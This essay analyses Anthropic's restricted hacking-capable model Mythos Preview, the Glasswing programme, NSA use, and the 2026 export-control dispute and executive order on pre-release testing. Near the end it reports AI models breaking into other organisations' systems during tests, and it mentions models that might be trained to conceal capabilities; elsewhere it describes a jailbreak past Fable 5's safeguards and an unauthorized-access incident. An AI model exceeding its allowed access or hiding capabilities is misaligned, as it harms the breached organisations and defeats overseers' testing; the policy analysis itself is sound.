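Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. But Anthropic chose the examples. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing".

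Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

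The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

In May the institute tested a newer version. It completed the company simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at the company simulation, but no model had completed the industrial one before.

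In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working method of attacking it. Anthropic had described the two skills together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

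The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had given Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might also have found many of the flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than those tools. The security company Aisle found that some small models with published weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

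If Epoch is right, Anthropic withheld more offensive than defensive capability. Without Mythos Preview, defenders could still look for flaws with public models, but attackers lacked a tool that was much better at turning known flaws into attacks. That favours the restriction, although defenders also benefit from exploit writing, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

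Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. A general release without strong safeguards would therefore have helped less skilled attackers as well as professionals.

### Which parts of government could use it

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, got access to Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of Axios' two sources said other parts of the department were using the model too. Later in April, Axios reported that the military's existing Claude deployments were not receiving Anthropic's latest updates.

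It was at first unclear how the NSA was using Mythos Preview. In June, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the agency was using it for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to help adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, these people expected the model to be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

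If the report is accurate, Project Glasswing's defensive purpose did not limit what the state did with the model. This would not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, since its policy for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations by January. But on government use, Anthropic's April announcement mentioned only that the company was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials.

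State access also had a defensive benefit that no private partner could have provided, because outsiders cannot inspect secret networks for flaws. An official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and found flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had claimed that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports the official's caveat that finding the flaws so quickly did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Even the official's milder account is a good reason to let a state use such a model.

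Civilian agencies had more trouble getting access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have Mythos Preview in late April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model. Axios could not tell whether turmoil at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, was part of the reason. But the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly evaluating the model.

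Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* explains why the Treasury and Energy departments were interested in the model. They help protect the financial system and the electric grid, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. They had little stake in the argument over autonomous weapons. The White House budget office told agencies it was looking into the matter. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it later said it was not giving any of them access, though it was considering safeguards for a modified version. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation.

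The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, which had tested the model. Allied governments without such a body depended more on Anthropic's choice of partners, and the White House soon became involved in that choice too.

### The dispute over 70 more organisations

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 organisations beyond the roughly 50 that already had it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House objected for two reasons. Officials worried that more users would mean more misuse. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

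The second reason assumes that the state and private defenders compete for access. If Anthropic's capacity had been fixed and split equally among organisations, expansion would have cut each share by 58%. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had made new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra computers would take time to arrive.

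Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The company had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, and neither side published figures. But on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participants, more than twice the number that officials had opposed five weeks earlier. Either Anthropic had found more capacity or the shortage had been less serious than officials feared.

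Neither The Next Web nor The Decoder mentions a formal order against the expansion. Anthropic still had good reason to wait for the government's agreement, since it was fighting the designation in court and trying to regain federal business. When the expansion came, Anthropic said it had first worked closely with the government and others for several weeks. Officials had therefore gained an informal say over which private organisations could use the model to defend themselves, and the public could not see how officials used that influence.

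The June group included organisations from more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic said the first group had not represented well. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new participants could affect more than 100 million people. If the 70 organisations proposed in April were among the 150 admitted in June, they lost about five weeks of searching for flaws with the best available tool because of the objection.

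That delay matters less if the White House was right to worry about misuse. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 companies alone, and that each addition made a leak more likely. But his argument counts against adding government staff as well as hospital staff. Anthropic could have limited the number of accounts at each organisation, or run the scans itself and sent the results to organisations that did not qualify for access.

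The government also had a possible conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks through secret flaws loses that access when someone else fixes them. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* argues that wide defensive use of such models would expose flaws that states have kept secret for years. An agency that already has such a model therefore has a reason to want fewer defenders to have it. None of the reports suggests that this motivated the White House, but a government that uses a model for attack and also influences who else can use it for defence will struggle to show that its objections are impartial.

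### Flaws found and flaws fixed

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank review, calls Project Glasswing a "differential access program", intended to let defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers get it. The head start reduces risk only if defenders fix flaws during it, since a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Some partners acted quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

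| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The number reported includes some flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without review because they had asked for them directly. Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic said that it usually gives them 90 days and that it had probably missed some repairs. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

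Three months later, the proportion fixed was still small. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's public records and found 26,153 suspected flaws of all severities. The detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the records.

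Even the higher count is less than 2% of the suspected flaws. That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because many suspected flaws are minor or false and the count excludes repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. The pace of repairs is more worrying. Anthropic expected the open-source code it had scanned by May to contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At about 85 repairs a month, the average implied by the dashboard over the first five months, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all.

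The security writer Bruce Schneier had criticised the May figures on similar grounds. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, he objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but it could have published more about how it counted them.

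Public models contributed more to repairs in some places. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. The shortage of people to check reports and write repairs therefore limited progress at least as much as the lack of access to Mythos Preview. This also strengthens the case for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that own the software they scan, such as water companies' suppliers, rather than using it to scan more volunteer projects.

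### The intruders and the length of the head start

A small group in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company, they guessed where the model was hosted. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later.

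The group reportedly did not attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The intruders could use the model, but no report suggests that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

Lindner concluded that if a random group on Discord could get in, China must have too. He gave no evidence, and a contractor's inside knowledge had helped this group, so his conclusion is a guess. But the incident weakens the assumption that restricting access to a model keeps out everyone the developer has not approved. It caused no known damage because of the intruders' intentions, which Anthropic did not control.

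Competitors' models were also close to Mythos Preview in capability. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) found no reason to believe that Mythos Preview was unique, and noted that OpenAI was withholding its own GPT-5.4-Cyber. By mid-May, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.5, which Epoch found close to an early version of Mythos Preview but much worse at writing exploits than the version Anthropic gave to partners in April. GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a wave of catastrophic attacks, which is mildly reassuring about models at its level but is weak evidence about an unrestricted release of the stronger April version.

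In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It ended its own complete restriction after about two months, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. People still needed special approval to use the full hacking capabilities of Anthropic's models, and in October the company replaced the Glasswing list with three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

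The head start would end for good once a model with published weights reached Mythos Preview's level. On the trend Epoch measured, a typical leading model would have reached that level in about November 2026, and models with published weights usually arrive some months after the best closed ones. Anthropic may have had little head start to give in finding flaws, since Aisle got results from small open models in April.

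The restriction probably lowered the risk of attacks for a few months, because it kept the model that was best at writing exploits from nearly all criminals while large companies repaired some of the world's most widely used software. Nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented, and many flaws were still open when the two months ended because repairs to open-source code were slow.

### EternalBlue: what happened when a state lost its secret

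The NSA has lost control of an offensive capability before. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote an exploit, EternalBlue, that let an attacker run programs on other people's computers over a network. The agency kept the flaw secret for more than five years because it was useful for spying. It told Microsoft only in early 2017, after learning that someone might have stolen the exploit.

Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. On 12 May, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files for ransom. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $8 billion.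 NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine and spreading to companies around the world. Western governments blamed Russia's military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

Microsoft's first patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but many organisations had not installed it or were using old versions of Windows that it did not cover. The same delay threatens Project Glasswing's results. A flaw remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and publishing the patch shows attackers where to look.

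Researchers later reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of EternalBlue since March 2016, about a year before the agency warned Microsoft. The group had probably found the tool and adapted it. A state can therefore lose exclusive control of a capability without realising it, and meanwhile leave its own citizens exposed to a danger it could have removed.

The EternalBlue leak resembles a theft of model weights more than the Discord intrusion, because nobody could withdraw the exploit once the Shadow Brokers had published it. Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue relied on, which made the exploit less useful over time, but a stolen model could find new flaws after each repair. Thieves could also steal the exploits that the NSA creates with Mythos, even if Anthropic protected the weights perfectly.

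### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

Until 2010 the NSA's director alone decided whether to keep a flaw secret or reveal it, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The government then created a multi-agency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. That process existed for most of the time the NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw secret, so having a review did not ensure disclosure.

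The U.S. government published revised rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for purposes such as intelligence. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosure or secrecy. Other agencies normally have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board votes on it. The board includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies, and it reviews each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year.

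The reviewers consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. AI should lead to more decisions to disclose, because a rival's model will probably soon find any flaw that Mythos can find.

The rules apply whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw that is new and not public. That wording covers flaws found by either a person or a model, so a flaw that the NSA discovers with Mythos falls under the process. The rules make exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, such as confidentiality agreements with companies. Flaws that Anthropic finds and reports directly to maintainers do not go through the process unless the government also learns of them.

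The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, whereas Anthropic and its partners found thousands in weeks. A board that discusses disputed flaws one at a time could not keep up with an agency that used the model on a similar scale. The board would have to set general rules, for example that agencies must disclose any flaw in medical or power equipment unless they can justify an exception.

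AI also creates a gap in the rules, which cover flaws the government knows about but not its ability to find new ones. An agency had to store EternalBlue for years to be sure of having it. With a good enough model, it could instead leave a program unexamined until it wanted to attack one of its users, then find and exploit a flaw within days. The agency would still have to report the flaw, but the operation might be over before the board met. Closing this gap would require making agencies with restricted models regularly search widely used software and report what they find.

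ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with two former officials, one of whom advises Anthropic, describes the company's Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the government's process. Anthropic decides which organisations may search for flaws and which maintainers hear about them first. Its normal policy is to publish a flaw after 90 days, while the government can keep one secret indefinitely by renewing the secrecy each year. Garrity could find errors in Anthropic's ledger because the company had published it, but the government's list of flaws is classified.

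## June to August 2026: government decides who may use new models

In April and May, officials influenced who could use Mythos Preview, though no published rules covered such decisions. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies a formal but voluntary role in the release of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate legal authority to make Anthropic withdraw two new models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was launching its newest model only to a small group of customers known to the government.

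### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

The departments had to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

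The order also told the departments to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

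The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. It does not limit how long the public must then wait. Under the order's terms, a model could spend 30 days with the government and then six months with selected companies.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the draft Trump rejected in May would have given the government much longer, up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the departments must consult. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive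 Order* points out that both versions expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Early access had support from both parties. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have it, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Mythos found flaws in classified systems, which supports the case for early access.

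The scheme is not entirely voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that developers "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label". The NSA can label a model using tests that its developer may never see. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but officials would know from it which models to worry about.

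The protection against licensing is also narrow. The order states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but another section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from demanding a licence under export law.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave approved defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States.

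Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Exporters can normally check published regulations to find out whether they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to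 block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to stop every foreigner from using a product.

The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the administration's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way past Fable 5's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

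Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the test with them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models the company tried could do that too, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

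Amazon's warning deserved attention because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from exaggerating. But a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 while leaving the other models on sale barely reduced the danger from this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. The department published no technical evidence to the contrary.

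The order also cut off defenders' access to the models. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An agency that uses a model on a company's servers can therefore lose access because of another department's decision, even when neither the agency nor the developer wants that.

### Is using a model an export?

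The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also allows the department to send "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

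Both grounds depend on the idea that a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This fits the transfer of a model's weights well, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives only an answer, so the rule fits ordinary use badly.

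The government had two plausible arguments. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. The government could also argue that foreign companies might copy the models through distillation.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the distillation argument weak. Export rules restrict showing foreigners in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, but not its object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules do not treat showing someone the object code as a release of the source. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a release of the model.

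The department's past position was also against it. Its export bureau advised in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. Even if remote use is an export, a rule about the military intelligence services of a few countries is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer.

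On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether he had followed the law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether he had tested every developer's models against the same standard. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

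Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The department could then send a similar letter to another developer without a judge having ruled on whether it has the power to do so.

### What changed before the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, the selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the safer Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone else. That makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

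Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique that Amazon had found. The company said the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts and passed those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the view that the original safeguards had failed badly.

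Beyond fixing the jailbreak, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for government tests, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for releases in his letter of 26 June, four days before he ended the controls. It is hard to call these promises fully voluntary, since Anthropic made them while two of its main products were off the market.

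Anthropic's proposed scale for judging jailbreaks could prevent a repeat. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what other tools can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others can find it.

Officials could then match their response to the severity of the jailbreak. They might ask for a new classifier in a minor case and demand the model's withdrawal only when a jailbreak gave many people a serious new ability to attack. Without such steps, the government has to rely on emergency export controls and private pressure, as Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to define the process.

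### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

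OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to about 20 customers whom it did not name. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which customers were taking part. Officials would have much more power if they chose the customers than if they only received a list of them.

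It was reasonable to be cautious about the model. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, it roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

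OpenAI objected to making such restrictions "the long-term default" because they kept the best tools from ordinary users, defenders and foreign partners, but it accepted this one as the quickest route to a wider release. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers were in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI then released it to the public on 9 July.

### Voluntary rules and actual pressure

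A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But Axios had also reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had "tested and approved" the model.

The official was right about the executive order, but a developer deciding whether to grant a request also considers what happens if it refuses. By the administration's own account, Anthropic had refused a request and received a legal order. OpenAI was deciding while its main rival's models were offline. Fear of similar treatment was probably not OpenAI's only motive, since Axios' source said the company had begun working with officials on the launch before Anthropic's shutdown.

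The table compares the order with what happened that month.

| | June executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer refuse? | Yes | No, on pain of civil and criminal penalties | Yes in law, but at some risk |
| Who judged the model? | The NSA's director, using classified tests | The commerce secretary, after a report from Amazon | White House offices, the commerce secretary and CAISI |
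| What did the government get? | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | Control over which users could return | A launch limited to about 20 customers |
| How long did it last? | Up to 30 days | 18 days | 13 days |

In both cases officials restricted the public's access, which the order does not provide for. Neither case followed the order's procedure, because the agencies had not finished designing it. Officials could fairly reply that they could not spend two months writing rules while ignoring a model they believed to be dangerous. That explains the request to OpenAI better than the letter to Anthropic, which contained no evidence for the company to answer and no conditions for it to meet.

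Some people suspected revenge because the government treated the two companies differently. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restriction on OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, is evidence against a campaign aimed only at Anthropic. The government may have used a harsher method on Anthropic out of hostility, or only because Anthropic had refused a request and had already put its model on sale. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because the department published neither its evidence nor a standard that applied to both companies.

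### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not release the text. The executive order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

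On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate the world's most important technology. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports his criticism and notes that the government had not explained the secrecy. Smaller developers had the more practical complaint that a company that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the rules, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out. The large companies were also confused. Late in August, people familiar with the matter told KEYT that developers still did not know exactly which types of model the government would review.

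"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month, according to Defense One. He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to running a copy of a model inside the agency. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest in judging such models, because it uses them to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The dispute over Mythos Preview raised the same possible conflict.

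The framework leaves out models with published weights, such as those that Meta and Nvidia have released. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants these American models to spread worldwide. But nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for these models than for ones the developer can switch off. Most are weaker than the best closed models, so leaving them out is tolerable until one crosses the NSA's threshold.

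Testing before release would also have missed the most alarming incidents of the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. A framework that begins 30 days before a release to partners gives the government little protection against harm during a developer's own experiments.

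Members of Congress criticised the improvised approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the treatment of OpenAI's customers as "No law. No process. No oversight." Another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, complained in July of "far too much confusion" over the vetting, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two alternative bills. One would let federal authorities halt a model. The other, from six House members of both parties, would require security audits by approved independent auditors. Either bill would give the government more formal power than the June order, but under public rules that courts could apply.

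### How much secrecy the tests need

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the model's score meaningless. Some of the NSA's tests may also use software flaws that nobody has repaired, or methods the agency uses against foreign networks. Publishing those would help the attackers the tests are meant to stop.

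The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because developers that don't know it cannot plan a launch and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to everybody. Disclosure does carry a risk, since a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold or to conceal what it could do.

Secrecy also hides honest mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model counts as covered if it completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a long-run success rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of being covered, and one with a rate of 60% would have a 17% chance of not being covered. The British institute published the number of attempts in its tests of Mythos Preview, so outsiders could see how small the samples were. They cannot do this for a classified benchmark.

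CAISI, a civilian US body, had published such results, but the administration weakened it just as the NSA took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI continued to test models, including GPT-5.6, without making its reports public.

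Republican Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he noted that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in the company's models. The NSA could run the tests that need secret knowledge while CAISI published the rest. The earlier project to detect conversations about nuclear weapons showed that an agency can turn classified knowledge into something a company can use.

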